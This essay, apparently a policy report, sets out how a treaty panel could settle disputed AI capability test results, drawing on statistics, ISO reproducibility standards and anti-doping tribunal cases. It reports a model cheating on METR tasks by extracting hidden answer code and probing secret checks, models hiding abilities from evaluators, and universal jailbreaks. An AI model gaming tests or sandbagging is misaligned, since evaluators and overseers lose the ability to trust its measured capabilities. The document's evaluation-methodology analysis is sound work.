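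A large p-value does not prove that the laboratories agree, because with only ten attempts each, their true rates could be the same or 60 points apart. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each laboratory would need about 40 to 50 attempts to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AISI's comparisons on The Last Ones have the same weakness. Scores of 3 and 6 in 10 can't by themselves establish that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was better than the earlier one or than GPT-5.5.

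Even if the panel found good reason to pool the two results, the interval for 9 successes in 20 would run from about 23% to 68%, which still includes the threshold.

All this assumes that the treaty's threshold refers to a model's true success rate. A treaty could instead ban any model that succeeds "in at least five of ten attempts". State A's 6 would then be a crossing, and nobody would need an interval. But luck would decide many cases. A model with a true rate of 40% would reach five successes about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. A state that wanted a ban could also keep repeating the test until the model succeeded at least five times in ten. If 20 laboratories each made ten attempts with a model whose true rate was only 30%, the chance that at least one would record five or more successes would be about 96%.

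### The decision limit

A panel can protect a developer against bad luck by reporting a crossing only if the model's score reaches a decision limit set above the threshold. Anti-doping laboratories use such limits for some substances. To set the limit, the panel chooses the highest false alarm rate it will accept for a model exactly at the threshold, then finds the lowest score that keeps false alarms within that rate.

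Take a threshold of 50% and a maximum false alarm rate of 5%. A model with a true rate of 50% gets 8 or more successes in ten attempts about 5.5% of the time, which is just too often, and 9 or more about 1.1% of the time. The limit is therefore 9. It is very hard to reach, even for a model well above the threshold:

| Attempts | Successes needed | False alarm rate at 50% | Detection at a true rate of 60% | Detection at a true rate of 70% |
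|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 13% | 42% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 34% | 86% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% | 62% | 99% |

With ten attempts, the panel would have about an 85% chance of missing a model that succeeds 70% of the time. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 14%. The panel in the invented dispute paid $120 an attempt for its own test, so 50 attempts would cost $6,000, a small sum for a decision about a ban. Models close to the threshold cost more to classify. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 55%, the panel would need about 600 attempts, which would cost $72,000.

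A score short of the limit doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. The panel could set a second, lower limit and report that the model is below the threshold only if it succeeds at most once in ten attempts, or at most 18 times in 50. Between the two limits, it would report an inconclusive test and order more attempts. Both states' results fall in that range. A treaty whose members feared a missed attack more than a wrongful ban could instead treat every model as banned until it scored at or below the lower limit, but a model with a true success rate of 30% would then be cleared on ten attempts only about 15% of the time.

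The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of laboratories testing a model. If 20 laboratories each test a model that is just within the rules, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The limits in the table have somewhat lower error rates, because successes come in whole numbers. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 laboratories is about 19% with a limit of 9 in 10, and about 48% with a limit of 32 in 50. The same problem arises if one laboratory repeats the test 20 times and publishes its best batch, or if a treaty counts the best result by any party.

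The obvious remedy is for the panel to repeat the test after the first alarm. With new attempts and the same 5% error rate, the chance of two false alarms in a row would be about 64% × 5%, or 3%. But a second test would miss some real crossings. A model with a true rate of 70% would pass two rounds of 50 attempts about 74% of the time, compared with 86% for one round. Repeating the test also protects only against chance errors. If every laboratory uses the same faulty copy of Simulation 1, the second round will probably repeat the mistake.

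The panel can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model finishes, as AISI does for The Last Ones. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 had never completed the attack, so counting only completions would have scored it the same as a model that failed at the first step. Step counts can't show whether a model completes the attack half the time, but they can help the panel judge whether a low number of completions was bad luck.

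### One network or many

More attempts at Simulation 1 give a better estimate of how the model does on it, but under an ability-based threshold the panel also has to know how much the result would change with another network. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks from the randomness of the model, and points out that many benchmarks report one run with no measure of error.

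If the panel tests *T* networks with *n* attempts on each, the variance of the average score is

variance = a/T + b/(T × n),

where *a* is the variance of the model's true success rate from one network to another and *b* is the average variance of a single attempt. Suppose the true rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 25 points between networks. Then *a* is 0.0625 and *b* is 0.1875. With 50 attempts on one network, the standard error is about 26 points. With 5 attempts on each of ten networks, which is the same number of attempts, it is 10 points. Repeating one test very often gives the panel a precise answer about a network that may be unusually easy or hard.

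AISI's newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones as on Cooling Tower. To estimate how long a security task a model can complete, AISI resamples both the tasks and the runs a thousand times, so its error bars cover both kinds of variation. Its estimates for long tasks still depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI warns that a larger set might contain tasks that are easier or harder for models.

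### How to count cheating

The scoring rule can change a result more than chance does. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid programs inside its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret checks were.

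METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the lowest one's interval. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

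A ban could depend on the same choice. Suppose the transcripts show that in two of State A's 6 successes the model read the server's password from a file belonging to the scoring program. If the panel counts those two attempts as failures, the result is 4 in 10 and the model is below the threshold. If it discards them, the result is 4 in 8, which is exactly half. If it accepts them as successes, the result is 6 in 10.

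One argument for counting these attempts as failures is that real networks don't contain a scoring program, so reading its files is little evidence of how a model would perform in a real attack. But a human intruder would also search a machine for a carelessly stored password, and a model that took the shortcut might have been able to finish the attack without it, so counting the attempts as failures could understate its ability. The best solution is probably to close the loophole and run new attempts, which would give the panel more evidence. The treaty should still specify how to count the original attempts when the panel can't repeat the test. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a laboratory could change its score by adding one sentence about the rules.

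Tasks without a clear finishing point have a further source of error, because a person or a model has to judge the answer. In a joint exercise by several countries, described below, two AI models judged whether other models had safely handled requests involving fraud and private data. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases, and that they were more lenient in most languages. If a lenient judge passes one failed attempt in five and makes no other mistakes, a model with a true success rate of 40% will appear to have a rate of 52%, and running more attempts will not correct the error.

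### Repeatability and reproducibility

Chemists and engineers have long had to compare results from different laboratories. They use two measures of agreement, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines in its standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*. Repeatability is the agreement between results when everything that could influence them stays the same, as when one laboratory repeats a test with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when some or all of those influences vary, as when different laboratories run the test.

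The standard represents each result *y* as a sum,

y = m + B + e,

where *m* is the average over all laboratories, *B* is the amount by which one laboratory tends to be too high or too low, and *e* is the random error of a single result. The variances add up in the same way:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r².

Here σ_r is the repeatability standard deviation, σ_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' biases, and σ_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. Since σ_L² can't be negative, results from different laboratories can't be expected to agree more closely than repeated results from one laboratory.

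To estimate these quantities, several laboratories measure the same sample several times each, a design that the second part of the standard (2025) sets out in detail. Suppose that four laboratories test one copy of a model on Simulation 1, in three batches of 20 attempts each:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average | Variance between batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 35% | 55% | 45% | 45% | 100 |
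| Laboratory 2 | 70% | 45% | 65% | 60% | 175 |
| Laboratory 3 | 30% | 25% | 50% | 35% | 175 |
| Laboratory 4 | 65% | 50% | 65% | 60% | 75 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The average of the last column is 131.25. That estimates σ_r², so σ_r is about 11.5 points.
2. The variance of the four laboratory averages is 150.
3. Part of that 150 is only random error left over in the averages of three batches. Subtracting it gives σ_L² = 150 − 131.25/3 = 106.25, so σ_L is about 10.3 points.
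4. Adding the two variances gives σ_R² = 237.5, so σ_R is about 15.4 points.

Two batches from the same laboratory would then differ by more than about 32 points only 5% of the time, and two batches from different laboratories by more than about 43. Both figures are the standard deviation multiplied by 1.96√2. A difference of 30 points between two states would not be unusual, even though these batches are twice as large as those in the dispute. Four laboratories are too few to estimate σ_L well, so a real study would need more.

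The decision limit of 32 successes in 50 allows for σ_r but not for σ_L. A laboratory that tends to score 10 points too high will still do so after a thousand attempts. If laboratories differ as much as in the table, the limit must rise from 32 to about 36 to keep false alarms below 5%, and a laboratory will then detect a model with a true rate of 70% slightly less than half the time. To recover the lost detection rate, the panel would have to reduce the differences between laboratories or average the results of several, because adding attempts doesn't reduce those differences.

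The standard fits AI tests badly in two ways. First, it covers only measurements on a continuous scale that give a single value, whereas an attempt at Simulation 1 either succeeds or fails. The percentage of successes in a batch is close enough for practical purposes, because the standard accepts values calculated from a set of observations. The second and more serious problem is that nobody has an accepted value for what a model can do. ISO distinguishes precision, the agreement of results with each other, from trueness, the agreement of their average with a true or accepted value. Ten laboratories could agree closely because they had all used the same mediocre scaffold.

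### What joint tests have shown

Government institutes have begun to run tests together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office. The network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third, larger one. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third.

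In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, UK AISI, the AI Office and an Australian team ran the same two models, which the report calls E and F, on the same two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode has 79 easier ones. All three teams began with common settings of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then divided the variations in temperature, budget, prompts and tools among themselves. The institutes meant to study testing methods, not to compare laboratories, and UK AISI's summary gives no figure for how far the three teams' results differed, so the exercise provided no estimate of σ_L.

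Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. A single attempt at each exercise would have given a different list of solved exercises almost every time. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but ten attempts were not much better than five. The formula for several networks predicts this when most of the remaining variance is between tasks. The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else the teams varied. With its ordinary prompt, Model E succeeded about 68% of the time on Intercode and about 11% on Cybench.

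The teams also found faults in the exercises themselves. The instructions for one Intercode exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another exercise, all ten attempts by both models failed, and in the transcript the teams examined, the model couldn't download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser. A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These are upper limits on the harm, since a better model might have worked around the problems. But a laboratory whose test machines block a download would get lower scores than one whose machines allow it, and neither could identify the reason from its own scores.

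Even the two published accounts of the exercise disagree. Seah and colleagues report that Model E's success fell as the temperature rose while Model F's did not change. In UK AISI's summary, Model F's success fell and Model E's did not change. One of the accounts has presumably swapped the labels, and a panel that relied on the summary alone would not know about the discrepancy.

The part of the exercise on fraud and private data was larger, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Singapore ran most of the tests and the other countries mainly translated tasks and judged the answers, so it tested agreement between judges more than agreement between laboratories. In a later joint test of how AI agents leak data in ordinary use, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) traced some disagreements between automated and human judges to different opinions about a task and its context, which better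 statistics can't resolve.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. The exchange was valuable because each company's tests could reveal problems the other had not thought to look for. But the tests mostly concerned how the models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive users or give in to harmful requests. The exchange also could not measure reproducibility, because that requires both laboratories to run the same test on the same model, and each company used its own tests.

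### What a laboratory has to disclose

One laboratory can repeat another's test only if it knows what the other did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, with 28 criteria developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion that applies to it. Many of the criteria would suit tests for network attacks equally well. Under the standard, developers should report the exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools, token limits, temperature, number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If people or programs graded the answers, the report should explain how, and how well the graders agreed.

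Two of the criteria would be particularly useful to a panel. Under the first, developers should state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before or after the test. A laboratory that picks its decision limit after seeing the results can always pick one that suits it. Under the second, developers should report the statistics that best represent the model's performance, which McCaslin and colleagues expect to be the average and the maximum in most cases. In their made-up example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs and scores 68.8% in its best. If the threshold were 50%, State B would quote the average and State A the maximum.

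The standard deals only with the quality of the report. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate the results, because the model, the scaffold or the test may be private. For a treaty dispute, descriptions are therefore not enough. A mistaken file name or a blocked download would not appear in any description, since the laboratory doesn't know about it. Another laboratory needs copies of the actual materials:

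- the weights (or access to the same configuration), scaffold code and settings that a finding has to identify anyway, together with every prompt;
- a working copy of the simulated network as it was on the day of the test, with its connections to the internet;
- the scoring program or the instructions to graders, with the rules for cheating, refusals and crashes;
- the plan for the test, dated before the first attempt, with the number of attempts and the decision limit;
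- the complete transcript of every attempt the laboratory started, including those it discarded, and the reason for discarding them.

Submitting the transcript of every attempt takes almost no extra work, because the software records them anyway, and it prevents the most tempting abuse, which is reporting only the best results. A laboratory that made 30 attempts and reported only its best set of ten could raise its reported success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 without falsifying any transcripts.

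Laboratories have reasons not to share their test materials. If Simulation 1 were published, it would soon end up in some developer's training data, and a scaffold that breaks into networks is itself a weapon. STREAM lets a developer omit sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, which then confirms this in the report. A panel could hold the materials in the same way and release them only to the opposing laboratory. Contracts can also prevent disclosure. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. A treaty should override such agreements where the panel is concerned.

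With all the materials in hand, the panel can find out where a disagreement comes from. It would first ask each laboratory to score the other's transcripts, which takes a few days and needs no new attempts. If State B's laboratory counts only 4 successes in State A's ten transcripts, the dispute is at least partly about scoring. Then each laboratory would run both scaffolds on the same weights, 50 times each:

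| | State A's scaffold | State B's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| State A's laboratory | 33 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| State B's laboratory | 31 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

In these invented results, State A's scaffold succeeds 64% of the time and State B's 34%, with hardly any difference between laboratories. In that case, both original results were probably honest, chance accounted for little of the gap, and the panel has to decide which scaffold the treaty permits. If success had depended on the laboratory instead of the scaffold, the panel would have to look for a fault in one of the laboratories.

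## How anti-doping tribunals judge contested laboratory findings

A panel that finds a fault in a laboratory's work still has to decide whether the fault matters and who has to prove it. Sports tribunals have dealt with both questions for more than twenty years, because athletes who fail a doping test often blame the laboratory. The rules come from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which adopted its first code in 2003. The revised *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* takes effect on 1 January 2027.

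### From the sample to the hearing

A case that rests on a laboratory result goes through five steps:

1. An official takes urine or blood from the athlete and seals it in two containers, the A sample and the B sample.
2. The anti-doping organisation in charge of the case sends both to a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved. The athlete has no say in which one.
3. The laboratory tests the A sample. If it reports a banned substance, the athlete may ask for a test of the B sample.
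4. If the B sample confirms the result, or the athlete gives up the right to have it tested, the organisation has sufficient proof of a violation.
5. If the athlete disputes the result, a hearing panel rules on the objections.

The anti-doping organisation doesn't have to show that the athlete meant to take the substance or was careless, since fault affects only the penalty. The athlete also can't argue at the hearing that the substance doesn't improve performance, because WADA's list of banned substances is final. For most substances any reported quantity is a violation, but others have a decision limit and only a reading above it counts. Many of these limits allow for permitted use, such as ordinary doses of some asthma medicines, while others allow for what the body makes naturally.

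Article 3 of WADA's Code sets out who has to prove what. The organisation must establish the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", which is more than a balance of probability and less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It gets a good deal of help from presumptions:

| Athlete's objection | Starting presumption | What the athlete has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The method or the decision limit is unsound | Valid, if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists or if it has been through peer review | That it is probably invalid, or that WADA never met the conditions for the presumption |
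| The laboratory made a mistake | The laboratory followed the international standard | That it probably departed from the standard, and that the departure could reasonably have caused the result |
| Officials broke another rule | The result stands | For a few rules, such as those on handling samples, the same as for a laboratory mistake. Breaches of most other rules are no defence |

When an athlete succeeds with the second objection, the organisation must prove that the mistake did not cause the result. The athlete therefore needs to show only that the mistake could reasonably have caused it. A paperwork error that could not have affected the reading is not enough.

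Athletes who dispute a method or a limit must first notify WADA, which may then join the case. If the dispute reaches the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal in Lausanne, the arbitrators must appoint a scientific expert if WADA asks for one. Involving WADA makes sense because a ruling against a method affects every other case that relies on it, so whoever maintains the method should have a chance to defend it. But WADA both approves the limits and argues for them, and the rule gives athletes no matching right to demand an expert.

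### A reliable test with an unproven limit

Growth hormone is hard to test for because the body makes it too. The pituitary gland releases it in about ten pulses a day, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold, so a high concentration is weak evidence of doping. WADA's test compares different forms of the hormone. The natural hormone is a mixture of several forms in fairly stable proportions, whereas the manufactured hormone consists of only one, so an injection raises that form's share. Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. A violation requires both of the athlete's samples to exceed the limit for each kit.

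In January 2011 an official took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier with two Olympic gold medals. All four readings were above the limits, and the International Ski Federation banned him for three years. The appeal is the subject of the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013). The table gives his readings beside those of Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier whose case came later:

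| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision limit for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Lallukka, A sample | 3.74 | 2.82 |
| Lallukka, B sample | 3.44 | 2.65 |

Veerpalu's lawyers objected to almost every step. His blood reached the laboratory in Cologne 42.5 hours after collection, although the guidelines preferred 36. The laboratory then waited another 23 hours before centrifuging it, which took the total past the 60 hours in the kits' instructions. The arbitrators found no breach of a binding rule. They also accepted expert testimony that delay could only lower the ratio, so it could not make a clean athlete look guilty. Kit 2 had given a reading about a third lower on the B sample than on the A sample. The arbitrators attributed this partly to the low concentrations in his blood, which made the ratio sensitive to small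 changes, and partly to the 57 days between the two analyses.

He also objected that WADA had refused to give his experts the test kits, and that the scientists who developed the test had a conflict of interest because they also produced the kits. The arbitrators accepted that releasing the kits could help dopers evade the test, and noted that a peer-reviewed journal had described how it worked. They found the method reliable. They were rather trusting in dismissing the conflict of interest because they thought the scientists were unlikely to risk their reputations.

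The federation lost on the decision limits, which were supposed to be so high that only one clean sample in 10,000 would exceed them. WADA had begun with 300 samples, but some contained too little hormone, and the ratios differed between ethnic groups. The men's limits came from 45 samples for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2. The chance that any of 45 clean samples would exceed a true one-in-10,000 limit is less than half a percent, so the statisticians had no data near the limit and had to fit a curve to the samples they had and extend it.

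The answer then depends heavily on the shape of the curve. WADA used a lognormal curve to set the limits and a gamma curve in two later studies meant to confirm them. The arbitrators thought the lognormal would have given significantly higher limits in the later studies. The lognormal fitted the later data badly, so WADA had a reason to switch, but the federation disclosed the change only in reply to a second round of written questions. The arbitrators also could not work out which suspicious samples WADA had left out, or why. Samples from dopers should be left out, but the limits would be too low if WADA had also left out clean athletes with naturally high ratios.

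Veerpalu's lowest reading, 2.00, was only 19% above the limit. The arbitrators could not rule out that it would have been negative under a properly calculated limit, and in March 2013 they lifted the ban. The federation also argued that he had admitted doping, citing his retirement, his delay in asking for the B sample and text messages from an Estonian ski official, but the arbitrators found no admission. Still, they wrote that many factors suggested he had taken the hormone, and that new studies might confirm the limits.

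The laboratory's accreditation made no difference to this result. The Court of Arbitration for Sport pointed out that accreditation certifies that a laboratory can carry out a procedure correctly, and that no accreditation covered the decision limits.

The 2027 Code would have made Veerpalu's appeal harder. Under the 2011 rules, the arbitrators required the federation to prove that the limits were sound, and its muddled explanations were enough for it to lose. Under Article 3 of the 2027 Code, Veerpalu would have to show that the limits were probably wrong, without the data WADA used to calculate them. A lack of peer review would not by itself defeat the presumption that the limits are valid, because consulting the relevant scientists is enough for it to apply. The change spares tribunals from hearing the same statistical argument in every case, but it also weakens the pressure that led WADA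 to recalculate its limits with far more data after Veerpalu won.

### Readings far above the limit

The German cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz also tested positive for growth hormone in early 2011, and a German tribunal cleared him. On appeal in February 2014, the Lausanne court banned him for eight years because it was his second offence. The arbitrators thought his ratios were so far above the limits that the exact limits didn't matter.

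A tribunal can find that a reading is above the correct limit without knowing exactly where that limit is, as long as it has evidence that no plausible limit would be that high. Similarly, somebody can be sure that a man of 2.10 metres is taller than 99% of men without knowing whether the cut-off is 1.92 or 1.95. Finnish officials reasoned differently about Lallukka, however, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka* (2014). The supervisory board of Finland's anti-doping agency waited for the ruling on Veerpalu, then cleared Lallukka in June 2013 because it could not be certain that the correct limits would be lower than his readings.

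WADA supplied that evidence by asking statisticians at McGill University in Montreal to study the limits. In December 2013 a Finnish appeal board refused to rely on their report because no journal had published it and a single study might not be enough. The study had passed peer review by June 2014. It used 21,943 samples. If all of them were clean, about two should exceed a one-in-10,000 limit, so this time the statisticians had some data near the point they were estimating. The new limits were close to the old ones, and Lallukka's readings were well above them.

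Lallukka gave his blood sample in 2011, three years before WADA published the new limits. The arbitrators still applied those limits to it and found against him. Skiers were already forbidden to take growth hormone in 2011, and the arbitrators treated the limits only as evidence of whether he had. If the limits had themselves been the rule, applying them would have punished him under a rule that did not exist when he gave the sample.

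Another measurement in August 2012 found that Lallukka had a ratio of 1.86 with kit 1, just above the old limit of 1.81. A small error in the limit could change whether that reading exceeded it, but not whether his 3.74 did.

### What a treaty panel could borrow

In the invented dispute, the method is Simulation 1 and the limit is five successes in ten attempts. Under the hybrid rule, a model that reaches the limit is presumed able to break into defended networks. Suppose the drafters chose five because they had tested 12 permitted models and none had scored above three. Given those 12 results, the share of all permitted models that would reach the limit could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 1%, the drafters would need to test 299 permitted models without any reaching the limit. There are far fewer than 299 independent leading models, because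 many share weights or training data.

WADA could repair its limits by collecting thousands more samples. The drafters can't do that, but they could check whether a score on Simulation 1 predicts success elsewhere by testing models that score 2, 5 and 8 out of ten on networks that no developer has seen. If models that score 5 do no better on those networks than models that score 2, the limit is in the wrong place. The drafters should decide beforehand which models to include, and finish this work before they sign. They should also document every excluded model and the reason, as the arbitrators in Veerpalu's case recommended for excluded samples, to show whether anybody had dropped an inconvenient model.

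Challenges to a test method should also follow different rules from challenges to how a laboratory carried it out, as they do in sport. If State B argues that Simulation 1 is a poor guide to real attacks, its argument applies to every model tested on Simulation 1, so State B should have to notify the body that maintains the test, and independent experts should hear both sides. If State B argues that State A's laboratory made a mistake, the panel only has to look at one set of records.

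Suppose the protocol allows 100 million tokens for each attempt and State A's laboratory accidentally allowed 120 million. The logs show how many tokens each of the 6 successful attempts had used when it reached the server. If none had used more than 100 million, the extra budget almost certainly made no difference and the result stands. If two had used more, State B has shown that the mistake could have caused the crossing, and State A must prove that it didn't. State A can't prove this from the logs, because without those two attempts the model has only 4 successes, too few to cross the threshold. The laboratory therefore has to run the test again.

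Whether a mistake would raise or lower the score also matters. If a blocked download hampered the model in State A's laboratory, State B could not use that to challenge the score of 6 in 10, because the fault could only have lowered it. State A, however, could argue that a blocked download in State B's laboratory explains the score of 3 in 10.

The reasoning about Sinkewitz would let a panel decide clear cases before its members agree on the limit. If some want the limit at 5 successes and others at 7, a score of 6 leaves the case undecided, but a score of 10 exceeds both. Such a high score removes only the doubt about the limit, because a model might also score 10 if it had memorised the solution to Simulation 1 or if its testers had given it a password. The panel therefore has to deal with objections to the method and its execution before it relies on the size of the score.

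### Where the comparison fails

Sinkewitz, Lallukka and Veerpalu each either took growth hormone or didn't, wherever WADA puts its limits. There is no comparable fact about an AI model, because its success rate changes with the scaffold and the budget. The drafters also have to decide whether to ban models that succeed 40% of the time or only those that succeed half the time, which more data can't settle. Growth hormone is still a better comparison than most banned substances, because the laboratory has to infer doping from a ratio and can't simply identify a foreign molecule.

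The difference affects fairness. An athlete knows whether he has injected himself, whatever the limit is, so a later correction to the limit doesn't take him by surprise. A developer may not know what its model can do until somebody tests it, and it relies on the published limit to decide whether to release the model. Treating a limit as evidence works well for a rule about ability, because a better test can show what the model could already do. If the treaty banned only reaching a certain score, a new limit would be a new rule, and applying it to a model released earlier would be unfair. Even under an ability rule, the members might decide to withdraw the model without punishing the developer.

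Sports tribunals can presume that a laboratory followed the standard because a standard exists and outside auditors regularly check compliance. AI testing has no equivalent accreditation system. A treaty that presumed its members' laboratories to be competent would be assuming the point in dispute, especially since State A's and State B's laboratories contradict each other. In doping cases, normally only one laboratory's result counts directly, so the Code gives little guidance on choosing between two. A treaty could require laboratories to earn the presumption through blind tests on models in which the panel had planted or removed abilities. WADA similarly had its growth hormone test checked with blind samples.

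A copy of the model's weights is the equivalent of an athlete's B sample, and a better one, because the panel can test exactly the same model any number of times, whereas blood runs out and changes in storage. But a sealed container protects an athlete's sample only from tampering after collection. An athlete can stop taking a drug in time to pass a test, but can't redesign his blood so that the test stops working. A developer can do something similar in training, long before the panel receives its copy, as shown by the models that hid their abilities until evaluators fine-tuned them. A second test by the same method would produce the same false low score, so the panel needs to try different methods as well as make new attempts.

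The greatest difference between doping cases and disputes over AI capabilities is the harm a missed violation can do. WADA chose a false-positive limit of one in 10,000 to protect clean athletes. By the time of Veerpalu's case, more than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positive results, and nobody knows how many dopers passed. A doper who passes mainly harms his rivals, but an AI model that is wrongly cleared might help people attack hospitals. Copying the one-in-10,000 standard would also make Simulation 1 nearly useless. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% succeeds in all ten attempts about once in 1,000 tries, so even ten successes in ten would not meet the standard. The panel would need at least 14 attempts, all of them successful.

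Veerpalu's acquittal would be hard to copy for the same reason. The arbitrators suspected him but cleared him because the federation had failed to prove that its limits were reliable, an outcome that was tolerable in sport. A treaty could instead let the panel keep State B's model under restriction for a fixed period while experts corrected a faulty limit, much as Finland provisionally suspended Lallukka in October 2011, before anyone had ruled on his case. His case took about three years to settle, often longer than an AI model's commercial life, so the restriction would have to be limited to weeks. That is feasible if the panel already holds the weights and only has to run the corrected test.

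## Weighing evidence that points in different directions

A panel judging an AI model will often have several kinds of evidence, from exam scores to reports of a real attack. These kinds of evidence can conflict even when everybody has worked carefully, because each bears on a slightly different question.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
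| Question-and-answer benchmarks | what the model knows, cheaply and as soon as it is finished | a model may describe a task well without being able to do it, or may have memorised the answers |
| Simulated tasks | whether the model can carry out a long series of steps by itself | the simulation may be easier than the real thing, for example if nobody is guarding the network |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get forbidden results from a model | that a particular harmful result, or a way round the safeguards, is possible | the outcome depends on the specialists' skill and time |
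| Uplift trials | whether people do better with the model's help than without it | they are slow and expensive, so they are usually small and soon out of date |
| Real incidents | that somebody, or the model itself, did the thing outside a laboratory | outsiders may not know which model it was or how much people helped |
| Developers' own statements | results of private tests that nobody else can run | the developer has an interest in the answer and chooses its own standard |

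Red-teaming results are especially hard to compare. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), discusses "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts to find one. In April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The gap may reflect how strong the two defences were, but the testers and their methods also differed.

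A real incident can settle whether a model has a capability. For example, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations in 2026, so no simulation was needed to show that they could. But a state accusing a rival may rely on intelligence that it won't disclose, and a lack of incidents proves very little about a new model. Evidence from situations close to the actual harm should generally carry more weight than quiz results, and recent evidence should carry more weight than old evidence, although these two preferences conflict in biology.

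### A conflict in biology

For *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues worked with dozens of virologists to write 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners at a laboratory bench. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The novices attempted a series of tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

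Those percentages correspond to four people and five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where it succeeded 68.8% of the time compared with 55.3% for the other group. Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely).

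A panel could turn the interval into rough probabilities by assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This would give about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and about a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. If a treaty set its threshold at a doubling, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models had not reached it, but poor evidence that they were useless.

The quiz and trial results can both be right, because knowing why an experiment failed is only part of laboratory work. A beginner may miss a spoiled sample, ask the model the wrong question, or be clumsy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation. On biology problems done at a computer, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models therefore seem to help novices less in the laboratory than at a computer,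 although the studies used different people and tasks. The models alone also often did better than the novices using them, so better-trained users might have got better results.

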